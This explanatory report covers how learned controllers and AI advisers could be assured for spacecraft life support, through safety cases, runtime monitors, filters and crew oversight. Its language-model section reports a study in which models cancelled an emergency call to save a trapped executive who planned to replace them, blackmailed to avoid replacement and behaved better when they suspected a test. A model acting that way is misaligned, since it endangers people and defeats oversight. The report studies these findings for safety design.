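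Engineers could try to prove that the carbon dioxide detector always reports a failure when the air leaving the beds contains at least 90% as much carbon dioxide as the air entering. They could also try to prove that more carbon dioxide in the outgoing air never makes a failure report less likely. These guarantees would be valuable for a small network, but they would not help if the sensor behind the beds were stuck at a low reading.

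### Injected faults and shadow mode

Because real failures are rare, most of the detector's examples would have to come from faults introduced deliberately, in a simulator or in equipment on the ground. A simulator can produce thousands of examples of stuck valves in a day, but only of the kinds its programmers thought to include. If the simulated valve always sticks fully closed, the detector may learn to look for zero airflow and miss a real valve that sticks halfway.

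Engineers can measure part of this weakness by withholding whole kinds of fault from training. With nine kinds in the simulator, they can train nine versions of the detector, each without one kind, and test whether each version detects the kind it wasn't trained on. Poor results would suggest that the detector may also miss faults that aren't in the simulator. Good results would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the same programmers created all nine kinds, which may resemble each other more than they resemble faults nobody simulated.

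In shadow mode, which AstroForge planned for its asteroid mission, the software receives real inputs instead of simulated ones but still controls nothing. According to mefby, EASA's concept paper also allows for such "shadow operations" to gather experience.

Engineers would learn a lot about a detector's false alarms by running it in shadow mode on the ISS for a year. A detector that takes a reading every minute and wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy readings raises about 44 false alarms a month. To keep to one a month, it can wrongly flag only one in 43,800. Engineers would know within weeks whether the detector was close to that rate.

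They would learn much less about missed failures. If removal equipment fails once every two years on average, the chance of no failure during the year is 61%. Engineers could deliberately introduce faults in a spare unit, but few people would want to do this to the equipment that is cleaning the crew's air.

Shadow mode also doesn't test the effects of a learned controller's decisions. Suppose the learned controller would have slowed the fan at 12:00 to save power, but the existing controller keeps it at full speed. The carbon dioxide level at 12:30 then reflects the existing controller's decision, and the learned controller bases its next decision on cabin conditions that its own choice would not have produced. Engineers can estimate what would have happened in that half hour only by simulating it, so part of the evidence again depends on the simulator. A detector avoids this problem as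 long as nobody acts on its warnings, because its output doesn't change the air.

### A safety case for the detector

A safety case combines such evidence into an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Researchers at the University of York published a method for learned components in 2021, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, and each has to support a claim that the next can build on. For the detector, the case might look like this:

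| AMLAS stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The detector can warn the crew but can't silence the fixed alarm at 3 mmHg or switch off equipment | Hazard assessment and wiring diagrams |
| Requirements | It warns within 10 minutes of a listed failure and raises at most one false alarm a month | Calculation of the time the crew needs |
| Data | The examples represent failures on this ship, with ageing beds and two to four people | Ground tests, ISS records and simulated faults |
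| Learning | The chosen network and training method suit the requirements | Comparison of the designs that engineers tried |
| Verification | It meets the requirements on failures it did not train on | Withheld failures and proofs of selected properties |
| Deployment | It works as well on the ship's computer and sensors | Shadow mode and checks for unfamiliar inputs |

The claim about the data is the weakest. When the detector leaves Earth, no set of beds of that design has spent two years in a spacecraft's air, so nobody knows how the beds fail after that long. The later stages don't fill this gap, because the withheld failures come from the same ground tests and simulator as the training examples, and a proof covers only failures that show up in the way the engineers expected.

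More simulated runs would not repair the link, but running an identical unit on the ground would help. Engineers could start it a few years before launch, then make its old beds fail on purpose. They could keep it running during the voyage and send the ship a retrained network. A delay of 20 minutes would hardly affect such an update. Halldale quotes EASA as expecting updates of this kind to go through a controlled and documented process, with no learning in operation.

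Even so, the case for the detector can succeed, because the claim in the first row is strong. If removal stops and the detector works, the crew knows within 10 minutes. If the detector misses the failure, the fixed alarm sounds after 83 minutes, just as it would have without the detector. The crew loses only the 73 minutes of extra warning it hoped to gain. That reasoning holds only if the crew doesn't treat the lack of an alert from the detector as proof that the equipment is working.

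The same data would not justify using a learned controller for the removal equipment. A controller can cause a failure as well as miss one, for example by heating full beds while they are open to the cabin, so a mistake could leave the crew worse off than if it had never been installed. Not knowing how old beds behave would therefore be a reason to refuse permission.

### General-purpose language models

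A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is even harder to fit into such a case. Its developer trains it on enormous amounts of text for no particular task, and the spacecraft's engineers usually can't inspect the data. Its operating domain is almost impossible to describe. A question of 100 tokens, which are words or parts of words, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible forms. Most are nonsense, but nobody can list all the meaningful ones. EASA's 2025 proposal leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. mefby reports that the 2026 concept paper includes it but strictly limits how critical its task may be.

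These models can also fail in a way that a small detector can't. In June 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of simulations with 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, which resembles a life support emergency, an executive who intends to replace the model is trapped in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels. This triggers an automatic call to emergency services, which the model can cancel in case of a false alarm. Most of the models cancelled the call in at least some runs when they faced replacement and had been given a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans.

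The researchers studied a related scenario in more detail, in which the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. In the tests that included them, explicit instructions not to endanger people reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

Both scenarios were highly artificial, as Anthropic emphasised. The researchers placed the decisive information directly in front of the model and left it few other ways to pursue its goal. A real company would be unlikely to arrange things like this, so the percentages do not estimate how often a model would do harm in ordinary use. The artificiality could also have affected the results. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5% of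 those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test.

Later models have done much better in Anthropic's own tests, though the same difficulty makes the improvement harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, showed far less behaviour of this kind but often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such remarks, some of the bad behaviour returned.

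Even a perfect score would be limited evidence. If a model never cancelled the call in 1,000 runs of a scenario, engineers could claim with 95% confidence that it cancels the call less than 0.3% of the time in that scenario. If the model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, the claim would not cover a real emergency of the same kind.

These findings matter less for an offline adviser, a model that answers the crew's questions but has no connection to the equipment. It could not cancel an alert, but it could wrongly tell an astronaut that an alarm was false. Ordinary mistakes are a more likely cause of such advice than a conflict of goals, and the Anthropic study didn't measure them. Engineers would need to test for them separately, for example with records of past failures whose causes are known. The model must not have seen those records in training.

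The findings weigh more heavily against using a language model as a controller, because a controller has the kind of power that the simulation gave the models. They show that a written instruction is not a reliable barrier, so something outside the model has to enforce its permissions. For example, if no circuit lets the model silence the carbon dioxide alarm, the crew's warning doesn't depend on whether the model follows its instructions. The findings do not show that a model in charge of the cabin air would harm the crew.

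## Limiting an AI controller while it runs

When engineers can't verify a learned controller, they can add a simpler, verified monitor, an approach called runtime assurance. The monitor checks the controller continuously and takes control away from it before the equipment breaks a safety limit. It is on board, so it doesn't need a link to Earth.

Suppose that a learned controller operates the oxygen valve of the 100 cubic metre cabin from the earlier examples, and that the valve sticks open and admits 2 grams of oxygen a second. The figures are again illustrative. Dividing by 32 converts the grams to moles, and the ideal gas law gives the rise in oxygen pressure:

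2 ÷ 32 × 60 × 8.314 × 295 ÷ 100 ≈ 92 pascals, or 0.092 kPa, a minute

The oxygen takes 33 minutes to rise from 21 kPa to 24 kPa, the ceiling set to limit the risk of fire. With a one-way delay of 20 minutes, data takes 20 minutes to reach Earth and a command takes another 20 to return, so the command would arrive at least seven minutes too late.

### When the monitor has to act

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a check that software runs on every command. The untrusted controller proposes a command, and a monitor predicts the resulting state. If a fallback controller could still keep the equipment within its limits from that state, the software passes the command through unchanged. Otherwise it switches to the fallback controller, which is usually simple enough for engineers to verify.

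The monitor can't wait until the equipment reaches the limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. In the cabin, 23.9 kPa of oxygen is still below the ceiling, but if detecting the problem and closing a valve takes two minutes, the level will pass 24 kPa. The sensor may also read up to 0.3 kPa too low. The monitor therefore has to act at a lower reading:

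24 − (0.092 × 2) − 0.3 ≈ 23.5 kPa

With an accurate sensor, that is 27 minutes after the valve sticks. The calculation is based on a pipe that can deliver at most 2 grams a second. If it could deliver 10, the monitor would have to act at 22.8 kPa, and the controller would have a narrower pressure range to work in.

Because the main valve is stuck, the fallback has to close a separate shut-off valve. The monitor works the same way if the main valve is healthy but the controller has wrongly held it open, so verifying the monitor doesn't get harder as the controller becomes more complex. Engineers also don't have to verify the monitor again when the controller changes, which would be useful on a voyage during which Earth sends up retrained networks.

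A closed oxygen valve is safe only for a time. If four people each use 0.84 kg of oxygen a day, which is between NASA's figures for rest and exercise, they lower the oxygen pressure by about 0.11 kPa an hour. It falls from 21 to 18 kPa in about 28 hours, or from 23.5 to 18 kPa in 51. Before it reaches 18 kPa, which is about the oxygen pressure at an altitude of 1,400 metres, the crew has to repair the supply, open a valve by hand or start a second fallback, such as a fixed flow. The 18 kPa floor and 23.5 kPa ceiling are both outside NASA's target range because they mark where someone or something must intervene.

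The oxygen monitor compares a reading with a boundary that engineers calculated beforehand. A more elaborate monitor simulates the fallback at every step and checks that the predicted path stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe. This works better when conditions change. If someone closes a hatch and halves the volume of air, for instance, oxygen rises twice as fast and the monitor has to act at 23.3 kPa. But the simulation has to be accurate, and its errors may grow the further ahead it predicts.

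### When to give control back

Suppose now that the main valve works but the learned controller is faulty and commands full flow whenever it has control. The simplest rule returns control to it as soon as the reading falls below 23.5 kPa. While the shut-off valve is closing, the oxygen pressure rises to 23.7 kPa. The crew's breathing takes 1.7 hours to bring it back to 23.5 kPa, and then the controller commands full flow again. The shut-off valve would close about 14 times a day. Engineers call such repeated switching "chatter", and it can wear out equipment.

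One remedy is to set the two thresholds apart. If the faulty controller regains control only at 21.5 kPa, the valve closes about once every 21 hours. This only slows the cycle, because the controller floods the cabin again each time it regains control.

Another remedy is to latch the fallback, which means keeping it in control until a separate condition is met, such as an astronaut finding the cause and approving the restart. Latching suits the oxygen valve because 51 hours is usually long enough to consult Earth. It would be a poor choice for a fallback that stays safe for only ten minutes, unless something else could take over.

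### From Simplex to an aviation standard

Runtime assurance grew out of the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed for control systems. Simplex addressed a problem in industrial and military systems, whose operators were keeping outdated software because a faulty upgrade could be disastrous. According to Crenshaw (2008), Sha's 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, describes a switch between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one.

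For example, a new sorting program may be fast but contain bugs. A short check can establish whether its output is in order and contains all the original items. If the output fails, a slow but proven program sorts the list again, so the final result is always correct. A cabin is harder to protect because running another program cannot undo a bad oxygen command, so the monitor has to reject the command before it does harm.

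The standards organisation ASTM International turned the idea into a standard practice, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only drones. The second, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems more generally and offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-stage assurance. The protective components must meet the assurance level that a safety assessment sets.

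For cabin oxygen, where an unnoticed failure is catastrophic, that would mean level A for the monitor and the software that closes the shut-off valve. The learned controller could have a lower level, which helps because the draft aviation standard for machine learning stops at level C. But Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn that even with runtime assurance, some confidence in the controller itself is still needed.

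They also advise against using it where a simple controller would do, since it adds cost, complexity and parts that can fail. Cabin oxygen may well be such a case, because a PID controller can regulate it. A learned controller that divides scarce power among air, water and food production better justifies the extra equipment.

### Filters that alter each command

Switching to a fallback is abrupt. A filter instead changes the controller's command as little as possible. One common kind uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter permits a command only if:

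rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. For oxygen, h can be 23.5 kPa minus the present level. If α is 0.05 per minute, the oxygen may rise by at most 0.05 × h each minute. At 21.5 kPa, the limit is 0.1 kPa a minute, so the controller can open the valve fully. At 22.5 kPa, it can use about half the full flow, and at 23.3 kPa about a tenth. The level can approach 23.5 kPa but not cross it. If the controller commands more flow than the limit allows, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies the condition.

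Shielding does something similar for a controller that chooses from a list of actions, such as "open", "half open" and "closed". A shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to is within the limits and leaves the controller at least one permitted action. Researchers also use shields during training, so the software can experiment without entering dangerous states.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues prove in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) that a related method is safe under three assumptions. The check must never approve an unsafe action, there must always be a safe action that leads to a state with another safe action, and the system must stay within the conditions engineers designed the check for. When a command fails the check, the software sends the limits back to the controller, which gets one chance to propose a better command before the fallback takes over. The method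 is meant for self-driving cars. An earlier design by some of the same researchers could respond to a missed obstacle only by bringing the car to a full stop.

A filter interrupts the controller less than a switch does. However, it acts through the same valve as the controller, so it can't help if that valve sticks. The cabin would still need the separate shut-off valve.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a filter on a modified F-16 fighter, covering 14 scenarios in five flights. This filter blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, whose share grows from 0 to 1 as the aircraft nears a limit. Pilots deliberately tried to exceed limits on acceleration, altitude and position, and the filter prevented this every time. The flights used human pilots, but the same method can supervise an AI controller.

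### Systems that act when pilots cannot

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, saw the danger with almost no delay but could not fly the student's aircraft. He radioed the student three times to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

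Auto GCAS predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It takes over when that path would come within a safety buffer of the ground, and it returns control once the aircraft is clear.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" last, because pilots would switch off a system that disturbed them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 previously had six manual warning systems, which often annoyed pilots by warning too early and had not reduced the accident rate. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues report one pilot's opinion that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off.

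The designers therefore had to define when an automatic recovery counts as a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery could still avoid the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so an automatic recovery that starts from that point on does not count as a nuisance.

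An oxygen monitor needs rules of the same kind, though not always the same rules:

| Purpose | Auto GCAS | Oxygen monitor (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | Does not act if a system it depends on has failed | Closes the valve if its sensors fail |
| Do no harm | Does not act during aerial refuelling | Never cuts off the separate supply to the crew's masks |
| Do not interfere | Acts later than an alert pilot would | Acts well above the controller's normal range |
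| Do not interfere | Pilot can interrupt it or switch it off | Crew can reopen the valve by hand |
| Prevent the accident | Acts when the recovery path would meet the terrain buffer | Acts when oxygen could reach 24 kPa before the valve closes |

The first row differs because a needless manoeuvre could crash an aircraft within seconds, but the crew can tolerate a closed oxygen valve for a day.

The US Air Force's Air Combat Command says that tests ending in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were representative, the failure rate is below 0.2% with 95% confidence. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues mention a reliability of 98%. That figure must measure something else, because a system that failed 2% of the time would almost certainly have failed during the tests.

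By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had the software, and the Air Force had credited it with saving four pilots. Lockheed Martin, which co-developed the software, later counted ten pilots and nine aircraft saved, according to Defence Blog. These counts are strong evidence that the system can save lives, but they leave out any crashes it failed to prevent.

Garmin's Autoland has a longer task: it takes over a small aircraft, flies it to an airport and lands it. On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that Autoland activated automatically and landed the aircraft near Denver without injuries. ABC News's *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reports that Garmin called the landing Autoland's first use in a real emergency.

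The pilots were conscious throughout. Heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that they put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland engaged. The flight therefore shows that Autoland can respond to a life support failure and land the aircraft, but not how it performs when nobody can correct it. Autoland also only has to work until the aircraft is on the ground, where its occupants can breathe the outside air, whereas a spacecraft's fallback has to keep working until someone repairs the fault.

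### Learned controllers in orbit

Several teams have let learned controllers move spacecraft or robots in orbit. *LeLaR* (2025) describes the first successful test in orbit of an AI controller for pointing a satellite. The developers trained the controller entirely on the ground and uploaded it to the satellite InnoCube. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing the standard motion control of Astrobee, a free-flying robot inside the ISS, with a neural network. The network operated inside a crewed spacecraft but had no control over the air.

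*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller combined with online safeguards. The controller was a network that chose where a small satellite should point a sensor. The sensor had to stay within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun.

Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with control hardware. The processor tests revealed a calculation error and showed that the software sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between them.

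In orbit, the Sun approached the target. The network turned the sensor away to keep it safe, so after about 1,250 seconds the sensor was no longer within 30 degrees of the target. The team also applied a "watchdog" to the flight data. This is a statistical model, fitted to simulated runs, that uses the network's internal activity to estimate whether the network will meet its requirements. The estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite missed the pointing requirement.

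A warning like that could give a crew time to prepare before a monitor intervenes. But the watchdog also rated this scenario as similar to its simulated data, so the flight did not test the watchdog on anything unfamiliar. The team left results for the guardrail, the part that can override the network, to a later paper.

### Where monitors fail

A monitor that shares a sensor with the controller can miss the error it is meant to catch, because one false reading misleads both, as with the shut-off valve discussed earlier. The monitor therefore needs its own sensors. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that any input processing the monitor relies on must meet the monitor's high assurance level, even if the controller also uses it, which makes sharing expensive. Voting among three sensors doesn't help if an astronaut has calibrated all three with the same contaminated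 gas.

A different kind of measurement, total cabin pressure, helps more. The stuck valve raises total pressure by 0.092 kPa a minute, just as it raises the oxygen pressure. If total pressure climbs while the oxygen reading stays still, the oxygen sensor may be wrong. But adding nitrogen also raises total pressure, so this check could cause a false alarm.

A monitor also protects only against hazards that someone has specified. If oxygen enters through an outlet in a sleeping compartment of 5 cubic metres, and a closed door and a failed fan stop the air from mixing, the oxygen there rises from 21 to 24 kPa in about 100 seconds. A sensor in the main cabin still reads 21 kPa, so a monitor that relies on it does not intervene, even though it is working as designed.

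More sensors would solve this problem, but only once someone had thought of it. The narrow supply pipe described earlier would slow the rise everywhere, including in places nobody had considered, but would also slow recovery after a leak. A watchdog might flag an unfamiliar pattern of readings, but each false alarm would make the crew trust it less.

Two monitors can conflict even when both work correctly. When a smoke detector goes off, a fire monitor stops the fans to avoid feeding the fire. Without airflow, the carbon dioxide remover stops working, so a second monitor tries to turn the fans back on.

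Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe two ways to resolve such conflicts in aircraft. One is to deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. This works for the fans if the crew can deal with the fire within 83 minutes, the time carbon dioxide takes to rise from 2 to 3 mmHg in the example cabin. But this approach can break the less urgent limit, for instance when an aircraft flies into forbidden airspace to avoid the ground.

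The other way is to design the monitors together, so that they choose an action that respects both limits. This can give better results, but it costs much more and takes longer. Six monitors form 15 pairs that can conflict, and twelve form 66. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* warns that if the software has to weigh uncertain dangers against each other, it may be at least as hard to assure as the controller it limits.

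Sometimes the controller has no safe action. Suppose the cabin must have at least 18 kPa of oxygen for breathing, and oxygen must not exceed 25% of the air because of the risk of fire. Both limits can hold only while total pressure is at least 72 kPa. If the cabin starts at 99 kPa and has a hole of one square centimetre, its pressure falls below 72 kPa after about 27 minutes. After that, no setting of the oxygen valve satisfies both limits unless the crew can seal the hole or add other gas.

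Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues distinguish hard limits, which a system must never break, from soft ones, which it may break when it has no alternative. In the leaking cabin, the software could break the 18 kPa oxygen floor first. At a total pressure of 60 kPa, 25% oxygen still provides 15 kPa, about as much as at an altitude of 2,800 metres. If the pressure kept falling, the software would have to break the fire limit too, because the crew would otherwise lose consciousness. It can follow this order only if engineers have written it down beforehand, when they can't know whether anything in the cabin will be close to catching fire.

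## The crew as the overseer on the spot

If oxygen collects in a sleeping compartment where no monitor is measuring it, only the astronauts can step in before it becomes dangerous. They have no signal delay, but that alone doesn't make them a reliable replacement for Earth as the human check on the software. To override it, someone has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. If each of these four steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the override works only 66% of the time.

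Time spent on one step also leaves less for the others. In the earlier example, a hole of one square centimetre lowers the cabin pressure to 70 kPa in 31 minutes, and the crew needs 15 minutes to respond. Suppose those 15 minutes consist of 1 to notice the leak, 6 to find the leaking module, 2 to decide and 6 to seal the module. If everyone is asleep, the alarm might take 5 minutes to wake someone, and she might need another 10 to think clearly, which would leave one minute to spare.

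### Noticing a fault

Four people could staff the controls around the clock if each took six hours a day, but nobody could watch well for that long. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. A crew will therefore depend on alarms.

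People have to believe an alarm before they act on it. The carbon dioxide detector described earlier raises one false alarm a month, and the equipment might fail once every two years, so the crew would hear 24 false alarms for every real one. In experiments that James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, most people responded to alarms at a rate that roughly matched the share that were true. A crew that did the same would respond to about 4% of the detector's warnings.

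The crew also have to know what an alarm means. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Cyprus with its pressurisation switch in the manual position. As the cabin air thinned, a horn sounded. On the ground, the same horn warns that the aircraft is not correctly set up for take-off, and the pilots apparently mistook it for that warning. They kept climbing while they talked by radio to an engineer on the ground, with no communication delay. Lack of oxygen then made them unconscious, and all 121 people on board died.

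That accident shows why life support is especially hard for its users to oversee. Bad air impairs the crew's thinking, unlike a failing navigation computer, and people short of oxygen often feel fine.

Lack of sleep is a more ordinary limit on the crew's oversight. Laura Barger and colleagues reported in 2014 that astronauts on the ISS slept about six hours a night, although their schedules allowed eight and a half, and that three-quarters of them took sleeping pills at some point. *Red risks for a journey to the red planet* attributes part of the lost sleep to workload. A Mars crew with more to do and fewer people to call on is unlikely to sleep better.

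### Understanding, deciding and acting

In 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel had gone out when the system sent the command to shut the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve to stop the leak.

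The stuck valve in the carbon dioxide unit could mislead a crew in the same way if a display showed the commanded position instead of the measured one. The operators at Three Mile Island could at least call in other engineers, as astronauts have always been able to do. McTigue, Parisi and colleagues attribute NASA's success despite frequent anomalies partly to near real-time support from a large team on the ground. The 2013 cooling loop failure showed how much of that team's knowledge a crew of four would lack.

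Even a crew that understands a problem may struggle to agree on a solution or carry it through. *Astronauts Struggle with Finishing Tasks on Mock Space Missions* describes a preliminary analysis of eight crews in HERA, NASA's simulated spacecraft in Houston, where people live for up to 45 days with lost sleep, noise and delayed communication. The crews finished the tasks under study only 20% to 60% of the time. Those tasks tested problem-solving and creative thinking, so the figures are more relevant to a fault that no procedure covers. They do not predict how often a crew would fail to close a valve.

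The last step can fail for mundane reasons. When a cargo ship hit the Mir space station in 1997 and punctured one of its modules, the crew knew they had to seal it off. But cables ran through the open hatch, and the crew had to disconnect or cut them before they could close it.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

Bainbridge's main argument is that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators then have to take over in situations the automatic system can't handle, which are usually the most unusual ones. Yet they have had little practice controlling the equipment, because the software normally does it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the most investment in training.

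In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 at night over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The French investigators found that the two copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. An astronaut who had to control the oxygen valve by hand would be similarly out of practice, but would usually have hours to adjust.

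Lack of practice also affects how much people rely on the software. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. The gauges were accurate throughout, so the students could have caught the omission by checking them. Some also followed wrong advice that the gauges contradicted.

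Over-reliance of this kind would undermine the safety case for the carbon dioxide detector, which assumes that the crew does not take the lack of an alarm as a sign that the air is safe. Under-reliance makes the warning useless, as when a crew ignores an alarm because the last 24 were false. Making the software more accurate reduces false alarms, but it also gives people more reason to stop checking.

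### Daphne-AT in the laboratory

Researchers at Texas A&M University have tested whether a software assistant, Daphne-AT, can make up for some of the missing expertise. It monitors life support readings, suggests causes for an anomaly and retrieves the procedure for fixing it, but doesn't operate the equipment. Most of its answers come from a knowledge graph, a database that links equipment, known anomalies and procedures.

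*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 12 people who had backgrounds in science or engineering and an average age of 25. Each did one session with Daphne-AT and one without, and in each session tried to resolve five life support anomalies, such as a failure of the carbon dioxide removal equipment. They worked in a virtual model of HERA and followed its procedures.

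| Average result | With Daphne-AT | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.002 |
| Mental workload, out of 100 | 45.5 | 66.0 | 0.002 |
| Situational awareness score | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.052 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if Daphne-AT actually had no effect. An anomaly counted as resolved only if the participant also identified and diagnosed it correctly. In the later journal article, Josan, Dutta and Abbott (2024) report that participants were also faster when they used the assistant. Participants' overall awareness did not change significantly, but two of its components, understanding and the demand on their attention, improved.

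These are large effects for a small experiment. They show that inexperienced people resolve familiar kinds of anomaly better with help than with a manual of about ten pages.

### Daphne-AT in a simulated spacecraft

The results in HERA were less encouraging. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes how each of the four crew members first worked alone on six anomalies, three with the assistant and three without. The crew then worked together on six others that were more complex, using the assistant for three. After the first mission, which ended in December 2021, Selva and colleagues reported significant improvements in performance, workload and awareness.

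In HERA, however, Daphne-AT made no significant difference to how long crews took to resolve anomalies, according to Texas A&M Engineering, which reports that eight crews of four stayed there for 45 days each. Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, mentions only 16 participants in four missions. The higher total of 32 probably combines two studies, since the project ran two in HERA, and *Validation of Self-Scheduling Countermeasures in NASA's HERA Campaign 6*, a test of planning aids, also had 16 crew members in four missions.

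In TWiT's *This Week in Space 175 Transcript* (2025), Daniel Selva, who leads the project, offers several explanations. The HERA crews were older and more experienced, and they had 45 days to learn the equipment, compared with about two hours in the laboratory. They also had a better alternative to the assistant, a one-page emergency chart instead of the manual. The chart, based on those for the ISS, matches patterns of readings to causes and procedures. Selva suspects such a chart is as good as Daphne-AT for simple or recurring anomalies, and perhaps faster.

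If he is right, the laboratory experiment partly measured how slow it is to search a manual in an emergency. The assistant would then be most useful for complex or unknown failures, but the experiments provide little evidence about those. The researchers did add failures that spread or occurred together, but Daphne-AT had information from the procedures about the equipment and its typical anomalies. Selva also points out that participants knew their air was safe.

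Trust does not seem to explain the difference. Josan reports average trust scores of 30.7 in the laboratory, 26.0 for individuals in HERA and 30.6 for groups there, with standard errors of about 3. But these experiments could not show whether people would catch a wrong answer, because Daphne-AT almost always gave the right one.

### Wrong and uncertain advice

In a later experiment, *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) assigned 30 people to an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person used it once with explanations and once without. Accuracy affected how well people performed and how confident they were in their answers, but had no significant effect on their trust in the assistant.

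With only about ten people at each level, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust. The result is still worrying, because a crew that trusts a poor adviser as much as a good one cannot know when to override it. Explanations improved performance, awareness and confidence. They also increased trust, which helps only when the advice is reliable.

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants were significantly worse at diagnosing anomalies whose cause remained uncertain than those whose cause was fairly clear. Daphne gave them either a verbal estimate of how likely each cause was or a numerical estimate with detailed reasons. The numerical estimates and reasons helped most when the diagnosis was uncertain.

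Tests of language models for related work point to the same weakness. UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes a benchmark of more than 600 tasks based on NASA spacewalks. The models were good at retrieving procedures but much worse at planning several steps ahead and handling contingencies. Knestel (2025) describes a small model that runs locally and answers questions about an experiment with remotely controlled robots. A preliminary trial with an ISS crew member showed that this was feasible, but the experiment did not involve life support.

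### What a confirmation is worth

*ARIA*, a 2026 preprint, proposes a language model for life support on Mars. Conventional fault detection and specialised software agents would analyse the equipment. The language model would then use their findings and retrieved documents to rank possible interventions for the crew. A person must confirm any intervention, and the language model's output never acts directly on hardware.

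The evidence is one hypothetical case in which, during a communication blackout, the carbon dioxide removal equipment deteriorates while the water in a tank of oxygen-producing algae becomes too acidic or alkaline. The proposed system finds an intervention that deals with both problems, and carbon dioxide peaks at 6.4 mmHg. Without the system, the algae are projected to die before contact returns. No real crew took part in either version. That peak is more than twice NASA's limit, and astronauts have reported fatigue and nausea above 4.5 mmHg, so the person confirming the intervention might be tired or nauseated.

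Whether her confirmation makes the cabin safer depends on how well she can tell good advice from bad. Suppose the model's first choice is wrong 5% of the time. Let c be the share of wrong recommendations that the astronaut catches and r the share of right ones that she rejects by mistake. If she finds the right action whenever she catches an error, the probability of a mistake is:

0.05 × (1 − c) + 0.95 × r

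An astronaut who approves every recommendation leaves the error rate at 5% and uses up time. If she can check the evidence, she might catch 60% of the errors and reject 2% of the good recommendations, which lowers the rate to 3.9%. If she can't check it and rejects one recommendation in ten on a hunch, the rate rises to 14%.

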